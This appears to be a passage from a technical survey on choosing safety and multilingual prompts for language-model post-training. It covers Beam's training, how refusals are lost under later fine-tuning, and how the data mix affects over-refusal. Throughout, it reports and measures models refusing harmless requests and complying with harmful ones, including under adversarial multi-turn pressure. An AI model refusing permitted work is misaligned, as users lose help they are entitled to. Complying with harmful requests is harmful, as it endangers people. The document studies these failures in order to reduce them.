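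Reward models can make the problem harder to see during training. In M-RewardBench, the ten best models were about 6 points less accurate on safety pairs in other languages than in English, compared with a gap of about 2 points on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues applied a single score threshold to responses to safety prompts across languages. One reward model accepted 23% of responses in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although it chose the better of two responses 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. The worse response to one loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English but +3.57 in Ukrainian, which was high enough to be accepted.

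A selector that relies on such scores can treat harmful compliance in a poorly served language as acceptable and drop the prompts as solved, even though the policy still needs training on them. Larger judges have the same weakness. On safety prompts, the gap in acceptance between languages was 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B.

### Selection that takes language into account

The nearest test of selection by language concerns realignment, which trains a model to represent a sentence and its translation similarly. Nguyen, Gaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Online Language Adaptive Sampling for Better Distributed Cross-lingual Gains*, sampled a language more often when its loss was high. One version scores language ℓ after t rounds as

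r̄ + c√(ln t / (n + 1))

where r̄ is the average loss for the language, n is the number of times the trainer has sampled it, and c controls the second term. That term raises the score of languages the trainer has rarely sampled, which protects them against a misleading early result.

XLM-R, a 560-million-parameter model, averaged 67.73% on three language tasks, compared with 67.08% under uniform sampling. The gain was largest for low-resource languages absent from the model's original training, where the average rose from 53.13% to 54.54%. The average for other low-resource languages fell slightly, from 55.88% to 55.65%. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average gain was 0.60 points, well within the variation between runs.

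So a training signal can direct more data to neglected languages. But Nguyen and colleagues scored whole languages rather than individual prompts, and they computed their loss against known translations, so they didn't need a reward model to judge unfamiliar text.

When a program checks the answers, a selector may skip a rare language because its prompts are too hard. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LANG* that a model's responses to a prompt are all wrong more often outside English. On one multilingual mathematics benchmark, their 7-billion-parameter starting model answered correctly and in the question's language 17.3% of the time in English and 2.2% in Swahili. If every problem had the average pass rate for its language, eight responses to a problem would all fail 22% of the time in English and 84% in Swahili.

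Fan and colleagues keep such prompts and add part of a worked solution in the same language, then gradually remove it. They provide this help for longer in low-resource languages. Average performance rose to 15.6%, compared with 13.9% for GRPO with a reward for answering in the right language. Performance in Swahili reached only 3.4%, so making prompts informative was not enough to make up for the model's weak knowledge of the language.

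### Quotas and the power rule

A quota by difficulty band doesn't guarantee places for any language. A developer can instead reserve places for each language or domain, but must decide how far to depart from the proportions in the pool. A common rule gives a group of n_i prompts the share

n_i^a / Σ_j n_j^a

where a is usually between 0 and 1. At a = 1, each group keeps its natural share, and at a = 0, all groups get equal shares. The table applies the rule to groups of 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 prompts, with a training budget of 20,000 places.

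| a | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group | Average uses of each prompt in the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.7 |

In the invented pool of 10,000 prompts, a = 0.5 would give the rare-language group about 210 of the 2,000 places and the safety prompts about 171. Filling 20% of the places at random gave them 12 and 8.

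Such a strong correction isn't always useful. *Centurio* (2025) trained models that accept images and text on instructions in 100 languages. Performance was best when 25–75% of the data was in English and the rest was split equally among the other languages. Giving lower-resource languages more than an equal share brought no further benefit. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* replaced 2,000 or 8,000 of 24,000 English items with items in another language. The models were already fairly good in Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay, and gained at most 2.3 points in these languages. Larger quotas therefore make most sense for languages with a large measured deficit.

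Repetition is one cost of a large quota, especially in DPO on stored pairs, where a prompt always returns with the same two responses.

A developer can still use an informativeness score to choose which prompts fill a quota. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) trained a model to write code in low-resource programming languages. The model solved 68.6% of test problems after GRPO on problems chosen by difficulty, compared with 52.2% after GRPO on randomly chosen ones. This is good evidence that rarity alone doesn't make selection harmful. But code is easier to check than an open-ended response, and a score based on an inaccurate reward model could fill the quota with uninformative prompts.

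Human labels can be used to check whether the reward model is good enough. With about 170 labelled pairs, the margin of error on its accuracy is around 7.5 points, just enough to distinguish 57.5% accuracy from the 50% expected from guessing. Training the reward model takes many more labels, and annotators are hard to find for some languages. *compar:IA* (2026), a French government project that collects people's preferences between chatbots, aims for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) adds that some languages have almost no data, labelled or unlabelled, so a selector has almost nothing to choose from.

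Translation is a cheaper way to fill a quota. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) translated the same 3,000 preference pairs into five languages, including Swahili and Bengali. However, *CAPO* (2025) warns that translated pairs often carry over biases and turns of phrase from the source language and may not reflect what speakers of the target language prefer. In checks by Gureja and colleagues, speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with the original labels on 80–87% of translated pairs. Agreement reached 94–98% only after filtering and corrections, so translation still requires people who know the language.

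Quotas also cover only the groups that a developer has defined and can identify. Dang and colleagues did not distinguish dialects within their 23 languages, so a quota for Arabic could be filled entirely with one variety. Prompts that mix languages may end up in the wrong group. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside English text, a standard language identifier labelled 44% of the prompts as English.

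Specialist domains make this harder, because a prompt can be rare in both its language and its subject. *CURE-Med* (2026) contains medical reasoning problems in 13 languages, without preference labels; 13.5% of the problems are in French and 2.9% in Bengali. If a preference dataset had the same proportions, a quota of 100 medical prompts would include only about three in Bengali. Separate quotas for every combination of 13 languages and ten specialist fields would create 130 groups, and 2,000 prompts divided evenly among them would give each about 15.

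## Beam and the removal of safety prompts the model already handles

Quotas are easier to apply to safety prompts than to dialects or mixed-language requests, because developers usually collect safety prompts on purpose and can label them. Developers still have to decide which safety prompts should fill the quota. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection AI reserved a fixed share of reinforcement learning for safety tasks when it trained Beam, an open-weight model, and left out the safety tasks the model already handled. The report includes no comparison run without this rule, so the rule's effect can only be inferred from the other results.

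### Safety tasks in Beam's training

Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them per token. Reflection AI trained two versions from the same checkpoint and later merged them. One, the agentic teacher, learned mathematics, programming and other long tasks, mostly with checkable answers. The other, the alignment teacher, learned conversation, instruction following, accuracy and safety. Each had a short stage of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then reinforcement learning similar to GRPO.

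Safety examples made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's SFT data. The company built this set in rounds. It trained a model, looked for prompts that led to harmful responses or needless refusals, and added them to the data for the next round.

Before reinforcement learning, Reflection AI dropped the safety tasks that the SFT checkpoint handled reliably, so that training would focus on unsolved cases. The company does not define "reliably" or say how many tasks it dropped. The remaining tasks included single requests, longer conversations and work with external tools. A judge model passed a response if it answered a harmless request, or if it refused or redirected a harmful one. Safety tasks kept a fixed weight of 5% in the training mixture, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one, so harmful tasks made up about 4.2% of the mixture and harmless ones about 0.8%.

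The fixed weight is a quota, so the removal rule is much milder than choosing the top scores from a single pool, which may leave out safety prompts entirely. The quota also strengthens the case for removal. If the model already handled 60% of the safety tasks and those tasks were kept, only 2% of the mixture would be safety tasks it could learn from. But the quota protects safety tasks only as a whole. If the model handled every task about medication doses, for example, the rule would remove that subject from the safety tasks.

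### How slowly a uniform behaviour changes

Reflection AI also worked out how fast GRPO changes a behaviour such as refusing. Let q be the share of responses that show the behaviour, and let g be how far their rewards exceed those of the other responses, measured in standard deviations within a group. The log-odds of the behaviour, L = log(q/(1 − q)), then change at a rate of

dL/dt ≈ 2κ g q(1 − q)

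where κ is a constant that depends on the training set-up. With g held fixed, a behaviour present in 99% of responses changes about 25 times more slowly than one present in half of them. The difference is smaller when refusing alone decides whether a response passes, because g is then 1/√(q(1 − q)) and the rate becomes 2κ√(q(1 − q)). A refusal rate of 99% still rises only a fifth as fast as one of 50%. The same holds when a model complies with a harmful request 99% of the time, so near-uniform failures are hard to correct too. Most individual groups from such a model show only one kind of behaviour, and Beam's trainer discards groups with saturated rewards.

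Some evidence from training supports this account. A related equation predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within groups. Reflection AI fitted the equation's constant on one run, then used the equation to predict the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for predictions based only on the best reward the model could reach in several attempts.

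However, the equation treats each behaviour separately. On harmless tasks, answering earns a higher reward, so the share of harmless requests the model answers should have risen or stayed the same. It fell, presumably because updates from the harmful tasks also changed how the model responded to harmless ones.

### Changes during reinforcement learning and distillation

The company measured safety with its own test, Iris Safety Evaluations. The table shows the relative changes the company reports for each stage and the results for the released model. The estimates for the earlier stages assume that the changes compound and come from the same version of the test.

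| Measure | Change in reinforcement learning | Change in distillation | After SFT (estimate) | Alignment teacher (estimate) | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | +8.3% | −4.4% | 86% | 93% | 88.9% |
| Harmless requests answered | −10.5% | +9.9% | 83% | 74% | 81.5% |

On these estimates, reinforcement learning cut the failure rate on harmful requests from 14% to 7% but raised it on harmless ones from 17% to 26%. Reflection AI saw the same pattern throughout Beam's development. Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious, and distillation then partly reversed the change.

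Distillation is the stage that merged the two teachers into one model, the student. The student starts with SFT on the data of both teachers, plus responses that the teachers wrote. It then writes its own responses to a batch of 512 tasks, eight for each. At every position in a response, one teacher calculates how probable it considers each possible next token, and training reduces

L = average over tokens of KL(π_student ‖ π_teacher)

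The student learns only from this comparison with a teacher and receives no reward. The alignment teacher supervises all safety tasks, and the agentic teacher supervises mathematics and programming. Some other tasks, such as instruction following, go to one of the two teachers at random.

A safety prompt the model already handles can still be useful during distillation. Suppose the student begins a refusal with probability 0.90 and the teacher with probability 0.99. A GRPO group of eight responses would often be all refusals, which gives no reward gradient. Distillation would still move the student towards the teacher, because the KL divergence between them on whether to begin a refusal is about 0.14. Reflection AI does not say whether it restored the dropped tasks for distillation.

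The student kept about two fifths of the alignment teacher's gain in refusals but only a sixth of its loss in harmless answers, so it copied little of the teacher's excessive caution. The report does not test why. The student began from its own SFT model, which may have kept it closer to the earlier behaviour, and the agentic teacher may have made it more willing to answer.

### Results on sensitive and ordinary requests

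The conversational test contains 1,500 conversations written by people, 100 for each of 15 kinds of harm. About half are adversarial, meaning the user tries to get round the model's safety training. Beam answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of harmless ones in a grey area. It refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests and 83.4% of harmful ones with an ambiguous purpose. Under the test's strict scoring, a response fails if it attempts a harmful request, even if it withholds the dangerous details, or if it redirects a harmless one.

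Beam refused 2.3% of 100,000 ordinary user prompts and redirected 1.1%. Twelve other open-weight models refused between 1.7% and 4.3%. Over-refusal therefore seems concentrated around sensitive subjects, although there are no figures for this test before or after reinforcement learning.

How reliably a model handles a task also depends on how much pressure the test applies. In one test, Beam never took the unsafe action when given the choice at a fixed point in a task. In another, a simulated user pursued a harmful aim for up to 15 turns, and Beam complied in 14.5% of cases. A removal rule based on the first test would have classed all of that test's tasks as solved. Small samples can also miss infrequent failures.

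### Rival explanations for the over-refusal

The removal rule could have caused the drop in harmless answers during reinforcement learning. Suppose the SFT checkpoint always answers a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, so the developer removes the question. Training on harmful tasks then makes the model more cautious, and it starts refusing to answer. If the question had stayed in the mixture, the new refusals would have produced a reward gradient to correct them.

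The ratio of harmful to harmless tasks could have had the same effect even if no prompts had been removed. Suppose a type of request makes up three times as large a share of the harmless tasks as of the harmful ones. If the two sets are equal in size, the request is harmless 75% of the time, and answering it earns more reward. With five harmful tasks for every harmless one, it is harmless only 3/(3 + 5) = 37.5% of the time, so refusing earns more, and a model that can't tell the individual cases apart would learn to refuse.

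Another possible cause is training on factual questions, which made up about 3% of the reinforcement-learning mixture. On these questions, the alignment teacher received half a point for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer. Reflection AI took steps to stop the habit of declining from spreading as over-refusal. The mixture also penalized unwarranted refusals in ordinary conversation, which should have made refusals less common.

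Model size also matters. In an early version of the project, the company increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters while keeping the data and recipe the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, and the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A larger model can probably better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. This single comparison can't separate the effect of the removal rule from that of the ratio.

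Another recipe suggests that removing easy safety prompts doesn't have to make a model too cautious. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define a prompt's difficulty d as 1 minus the average reward of several responses from the SFT model. They discard prompts below a threshold and draw from the rest in proportion to

exp(−(d − d\*)² / (2s²))

where d\* is the target difficulty and s sets how strictly the selection keeps to it. If d\* were 0.5 and s were 0.15, a prompt with a difficulty of 0.2 would have about one seventh the weight of a prompt at the target. They report better safety and significantly less over-refusal than existing methods, on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But their training also includes harmless prompts and a reward for offering constructive advice, which may account for the low over-refusal.

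Sun and colleagues also remove the part of each safety update that would reduce reasoning performance, but they make no matching correction to protect refusals from reasoning training.

Four runs from Beam's SFT checkpoint could separate the main explanations. Two would use the removal rule and two would not, with each pair covering harmless-to-harmful task ratios of 1:5 and 1:1. If removal is the cause, the model's performance should decline most on tasks like those removed, at both ratios.

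### Reinforcement learning without safety prompts

Beam's alignment teacher still had 5% of its training reserved for safety. How much protection dropped tasks need depends partly on whether a model keeps refusing harmful requests when its training includes no safety prompts. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, examined models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming problems with automatically checked answers. They compared each model with its starting model on 1,418 harmful or contentious prompts from five test sets, and did the same for two models trained by SFT on reasoning examples.

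On average, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points with reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points with SFT. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can maintain or improve safety. The results for individual models are less reassuring. The table combines the five test sets, weighting each by its number of prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful responses before | Harmful responses after |
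|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, programming | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
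| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which responded harmfully to about 60% of the prompts and so had few refusals to lose. The three models that started from instruction-tuned versions, which do have safety training, all got slightly worse. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the whole increase came from the largest test set, where the rate of harmful responses rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. That difference is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

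Even so, reinforcement learning did far less damage than SFT from the same starting point, which agrees with the earlier results on forgetting in general. The test sets contain only harmful or contentious prompts, so these figures don't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

Cho and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. Let s be the chance that a particular line of response is safe and g the chance that it earns the reward, and let w = exp(g/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For the best policy under that penalty, the safety rate changes by

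Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and average are over the starting model's responses. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. The theorem applies to each prompt separately and assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, so it leaves out the effect that training on mathematics can have on refusals through shared weights.

They also give an upper bound for cases in which success and safety are related, but it is often too loose to help. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, a penalty so weak that the ideal policy would give almost only successful responses. If a share p of the starting model's responses succeed, the bound is then about √(1/p − 1). At p = 0.5 this equals 1, which allows the safety rate to fall from 100% to zero.

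### Refusals that later fine-tuning overwrites

The way a model refuses may affect how easily it loses the habit of refusing. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are easy to learn and to lose because they have little to do with the request or the model's usual language. About half of one Llama model's responses to 1,000 harmful prompts began with the same few words, while the most common opening for harmless prompts appeared in about 1% of responses.

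Researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or an explanation suited to each request. Within about 100 steps, it learned to reproduce the refusal and the unrelated sentence almost perfectly, including on prompts it had not seen. In a separate check on four prompts, the gradient in the model's output layer had a size of 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary string and 7.3 for an explanation. The model therefore needed a larger change to produce a stock refusal than to produce an explanation.

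To test retention, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, then ran SFT on 10,000 harmless ones. The table shows the share of harmful responses to 520 test prompts before and after the second stage.

| Model | Trained on fixed refusals | Trained on a chat model's usual responses | Trained on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
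| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Training on explanations gave the lowest rate of harmful responses at both stages, but all the models became much less safe between the two. With Qwen, the rate rose by 29.9 points after training on explanations and 25.6 points after training on fixed refusals, so explanations finished ahead only because they started with a lower rate. With Llama, the rate rose less after training on explanations, by 25.5 points compared with 38.0.

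A further experiment trained the Llama models for three passes of SFT on 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems. The refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model trained on fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the one trained on explanations. Over-refusal before this stage was almost the same in both models (9.2% and 9.6%), so general caution does not explain the second model's higher refusal rate on harmful prompts.

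These losses are far larger than those Cho and colleagues found after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training method probably explains much of the difference, since the two SFT models in their study also became much less safe. The starting models also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave base models a small amount of safety training, which still left them responding harmfully to many prompts, while the instruction-tuned Qwen models had received their developer's full post-training. A controlled comparison would continue training the same safety-tuned model on the same mathematics problems with each method.

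### Consistent refusals and lasting refusals

Preference training produced the clearest case of a model that tested as safe and then lost that safety in later training. Zhang and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Mistral model with DPO on 10,000 prompts whose preference pairs contrasted safe and unsafe responses. The model then responded harmfully to 0.06% of the test prompts, but subsequent SFT on ordinary instructions raised the rate to 75.4%. When the preferred responses were chosen to be both safe and helpful, the rate after SFT was still 71.3%.

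Before that last stage, any rule based on pass rate or reward variance would have classed nearly all the test prompts as solved, but this was a poor guide to whether the model would still refuse them afterwards. A response-entropy score would also rank prompts that get stock refusals lowest, even though those refusals may be the easiest to overwrite.

Beam's recipe avoids the most dangerous version of this sequence, which would drop solved safety prompts just before SFT on another model's answers to ordinary questions. Beam's SFT examples reason about each request instead of repeating a stock refusal, other safety tasks stayed in the mixture throughout reinforcement learning, and the alignment teacher supervised safety tasks again during distillation.

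A developer can also keep the dropped tasks as a test set and resample them at each checkpoint. A decline too small to notice on any single task could still show up across the group, and the developer could then return the affected tasks to training.

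## How much ordinary data keeps a safety-tuned model from refusing too often

Beam became more likely to refuse harmless requests during reinforcement learning in which harmful tasks outnumbered harmless ones five to one. Experiments in which other developers varied the mixture show that over-refusal depends on how much harmless data the training contains and how closely that data resembles the harmful requests. Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), some used reinforcement learning, and very few used preference pairs.

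### Testing harmful and harmless requests together

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on both harmful and harmless questions, because a model can get a perfect score on harmful ones by refusing everything. It has 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, 25 of each of ten types, such as figures of speech, violence in video games and the private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are harmful versions of these, changed as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Annotators labelled each response as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A partial refusal might warn that killing time is unsafe and then suggest ways to pass the time at an airport.

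With its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. A Mistral model refused almost no harmless questions, but it also complied with the most dangerous questions. GPT-4 refused all but one of the harmful questions and fully refused only 16 (6.4%) of the harmless ones. Thirteen of those 16 refusals concerned fictional characters' private details, so a model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse about half the requests of one type.

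The test soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) report in *OR-Bench* that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered nearly all 250 harmless questions properly, so they used models to generate a larger set. A model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and rewrote each one as five harmless requests, and three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models refused. The benchmark also has a separate set of 600 harmful prompts. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between how often a model refused harmful prompts and how often it refused hard harmless ones was 0.89. A drop in over-refusal may therefore only mean that a model has become less cautious in general.

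Prompts were chosen for the hard set based on models' refusals, so the set is useful for comparing models but doesn't show how often ordinary users meet a needless refusal. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote, or about 1,400 of the 80,000, are harmful. Models are more likely to refuse these than the others, so the hard set may include some prompts that deserve refusal. Counting refusals also misses responses that fall between refusing and answering. For health questions, *Health-ORSC-Bench*, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, also measures whether a model gives safe general guidance without enabling harm.

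### Three failed attempts with DPO

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe the safety training of a Brazilian-Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before this training, the model refused only about 1–3% of harmful requests. Three attempts at DPO failed, two of them on an earlier generation of the model. Two used preference pairs from existing datasets. The other used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses and good refusals as the preferred ones.

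By the end of that attempt, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average implicit reward gap of 1.03, but it still refused none of 16 new harmful requests. A developer who checked only the ranking would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked. The implicit reward of the preferred refusals had risen to 0.85. Since this reward is β times the change in log-probability, and β was 0.1, the refusals had become about e^8.5, or 4,900, times more likely. Over a 50-token refusal, however, that averages only about 19% per token, so the first word of a harmful answer could easily remain much more likely than the first word of a refusal.

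### A fixed number of general examples

Menezes and colleagues succeeded with SFT on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general instructions. At first, they had 50 harmful seed prompts, and general examples made up about 49% of the mixture. They then increased the seeds to 465 and generated 1,539 refusals from them, but kept the general examples at 200. The general share fell to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. The table shows this version and the next two.

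| Version | Refusals | Helpful answers | General examples | General share | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,539 | 145 | 200 | 10.6% | 16 of 16 | 17 of 34 |
| 3 | 1,539 | 145 | 1,700 | 48.7% | 14 of 16 | 8 of 34 |
| 4 | 1,539 | 280 | 1,700 | 48.3% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

Version 3 kept all the refusal examples and restored the share of general data to about half, which more than halved over-refusal. The number of refusal examples therefore can't fully explain over-refusal. Some of the remaining errors were refusals to help with sensitive situations, such as supporting a friend in crisis, so version 4 added more examples of helpful answers in such situations. Over-refusal fell again, although the drop from eight refusals to four could be due to chance.

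A quota can fail in the same way if the developer sets it as a number of examples and the rest of the data then grows. To keep a share s alongside R other examples, the number of examples in the quota has to be

G = R s / (1 − s)

Version 2 had 1,684 refusals and helpful answers combined, so keeping the general share at 49% would have taken about 1,620 general examples instead of 200. Likewise, if the budget for the invented pool grew from 2,000 prompts to 10,000, a fixed quota of 40 safety prompts would shrink from 2% of the budget to 0.4%.

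### From 10% to 60% general data

Menezes and colleagues then trained six models with the same 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers, changing only the share of general data. The table gives their results as counts and adds the number of general examples each share requires. The count of refusals of harmless prompts at 30% is derived from a combined score in the paper. Over-refusal fell steadily between 10% and 50%, so the result at 20% lies between those for the next lower and next higher shares.

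| General share | General examples (calculated) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 202 | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 (32.4%) |
| 20% | 455 | 16 of 16 | between 5 and 11 of 34 |
| 30% | 780 | 16 of 16 | 5 of 34 (14.7%) |
| 40% | 1,213 | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 (8.8%) |
| 50% | 1,819 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 (5.9%) |
| 60% | 2,729 | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |

The paper recommends 40%, but these tests are too small to identify a best share. Version 4 has almost the same mixture as the run at 50%, yet it refused four harmless requests instead of two, and 15 harmful requests instead of 14. The rise in over-refusal at 60% is no larger than this difference of two requests. The harmful set is even less informative, because a model that refuses only 83% of harmful requests has a 5% chance of refusing all 16. The large drop in over-refusal between 10% and 50% is much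 better supported, although each share had only one training run.

The amount of training probably changed too. If each run made three passes over its data, as the recipe specifies, the run at 60% had more than twice as many updates as the run at 10%. Varying the share while keeping the number of updates fixed would separate its effect from that of longer training.

For the final test, Menezes and colleagues expanded the test sets to 218 harmful and 184 harmless requests. Version 4 refused 97.2% of the harmful requests (95% interval 94.1–98.7%) and 17, or 9.2%, of the harmless ones (5.8–14.3%). This is good evidence that the chosen mixture works, but they didn't repeat the scan on the larger sets. Another Portuguese model also refused 17 harmless requests, but none of the ones Version 4 refused. Two models with equal over-refusal rates can therefore need quite different prompts to correct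 them.

### Harmless requests with the wording of harmful ones

In *Manacá*'s scan, the general examples were ordinary instructions. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that such examples miss the main cause of over-refusal. If a model learns to refuse a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, it may associate refusal with "can you help me" and "create a video" as well as with the deception. They call these harmless phrases refusal triggers.

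A simplified model shows why adding more generic data may not help. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal are

a + b·h + c·w

where h is 1 for a harmful purpose and w is 1 for wording typical of harmful requests, and both are otherwise 0. Every harmful training example has h = w = 1, and every generic example has h = w = 0. The data then cannot show whether the purpose or the wording calls for a refusal. With a = −4 and b = c = 4, the model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 2% of generic ones, which looks excellent. But it also refuses half of all harmless requests that share the wording of harmful ones, because their log-odds are −4 + 4 = 0. Only examples with h = 0 and w = 1 can correct this.

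To make such examples, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful purpose from harmful training requests while changing as little else as possible. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for ways to retrieve them legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these matched requests. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When they weighted the loss on harmless data at 0.8 and the loss on refusals at 0.2, it still refused 71.4%.

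They then compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 generic instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. They used versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 that others had modified to remove most refusals. For reinforcement learning, they used PPO with a rule-based safety reward. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answers without a standard refusal phrase, averaged here over three test sets.

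| Model | Training | Harmless data | Ordinary questions refused | Mathematics problems refused | OR-Bench hard prompts refused | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | None | none | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | SFT | Generic | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B | SFT | Matched | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | Reinforcement learning | Generic | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 2.8% |
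| Llama 3, 8B | Reinforcement learning | Matched | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | None | none | 3.3% | 0% | 10.4% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | SFT | Generic | 43.3% | 30.4% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | SFT | Matched | 15.0% | 0% | 51.6% | 3.2% |

In all three comparisons, the matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal and let somewhat more harmful requests through. The paper claims that they bring refusals below the starting model's level, but its results show more refusals after SFT than before on nearly every harmless test. The models still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts.

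The comparison may also favour the matched set. A model just trained on thousands of ordinary instructions should not refuse 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, so the generic examples probably had unusually little influence in that run. If both runs had the same number of updates, the trainer would have repeated each matched example about 90 times as often as each generic one.

A further test avoids most of these problems. Xue and colleagues rewrote the matched examples to be less and less like the harmful requests. The Llama 3 model refused 21.1% of ordinary questions after training on the original matched set, 54.6% after training on looser versions of the same requests, and 60.3% after training on the loosest, about the same as with generic data. Attack success fell from 8.0% to about 4% on one of the harmful sets. So the resemblance to harmful requests seems to account for most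 of the matched set's benefit.

### Paired requests on one topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested matched examples on a larger scale with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They wanted it to refuse requests for political persuasion but still answer factual questions about politics. Their test has 1,539 pairs of prompts, with both prompts in a pair on the same topic. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in a refugee policy, and the other is a request to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious. They used supervised training to make the model reproduce refusals of persuasion requests, while a KL penalty on harmless prompts kept its responses close to the original model's.

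Training on refusals alone raised the refusal rate for persuasion requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. On three general tests of harmful requests, unsafe responses fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. Those results don't show that the model also became much more likely to refuse harmless questions. It refused 74% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 2% before the training.

In a separate comparison, they added 4,986 harmless prompts from similar pairs to about 32,400 refusals. Refusals on the harmless side of the test pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals on the harmful side fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. That is about 443 fewer needless refusals and 64 more answers to requests the model should have refused. The 28.7-point drop on the harmless side is far larger than the differences between random seeds, which reached 6.5 points on that side.

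The improvement was also limited to the kind of prompt added. In another version of the experiment, the training already included 5,000 general harmless examples. The model refused 13.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, which cover topics such as puns and video games, but it still refused 53.0% of the harmless prompts in the pairs, which were factual questions about politics. Adding 5,000 paired harmless prompts reduced refusals on the pairs to 4.6% and left the XSTest rate unchanged. In a second model, refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while the XSTest rate barely changed.

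The source of the answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to general prompts with the target model's own, after checking that none were refusals. Over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models forget less when they train on their own responses, although the check for refusals may also have contributed.

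### Mixing ratios in reinforcement learning

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason before answering. Each training set had 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful and the rest harmless. A moderation tool scored the safety of responses to harmful prompts, and a reward model scored the helpfulness of responses to harmless ones.

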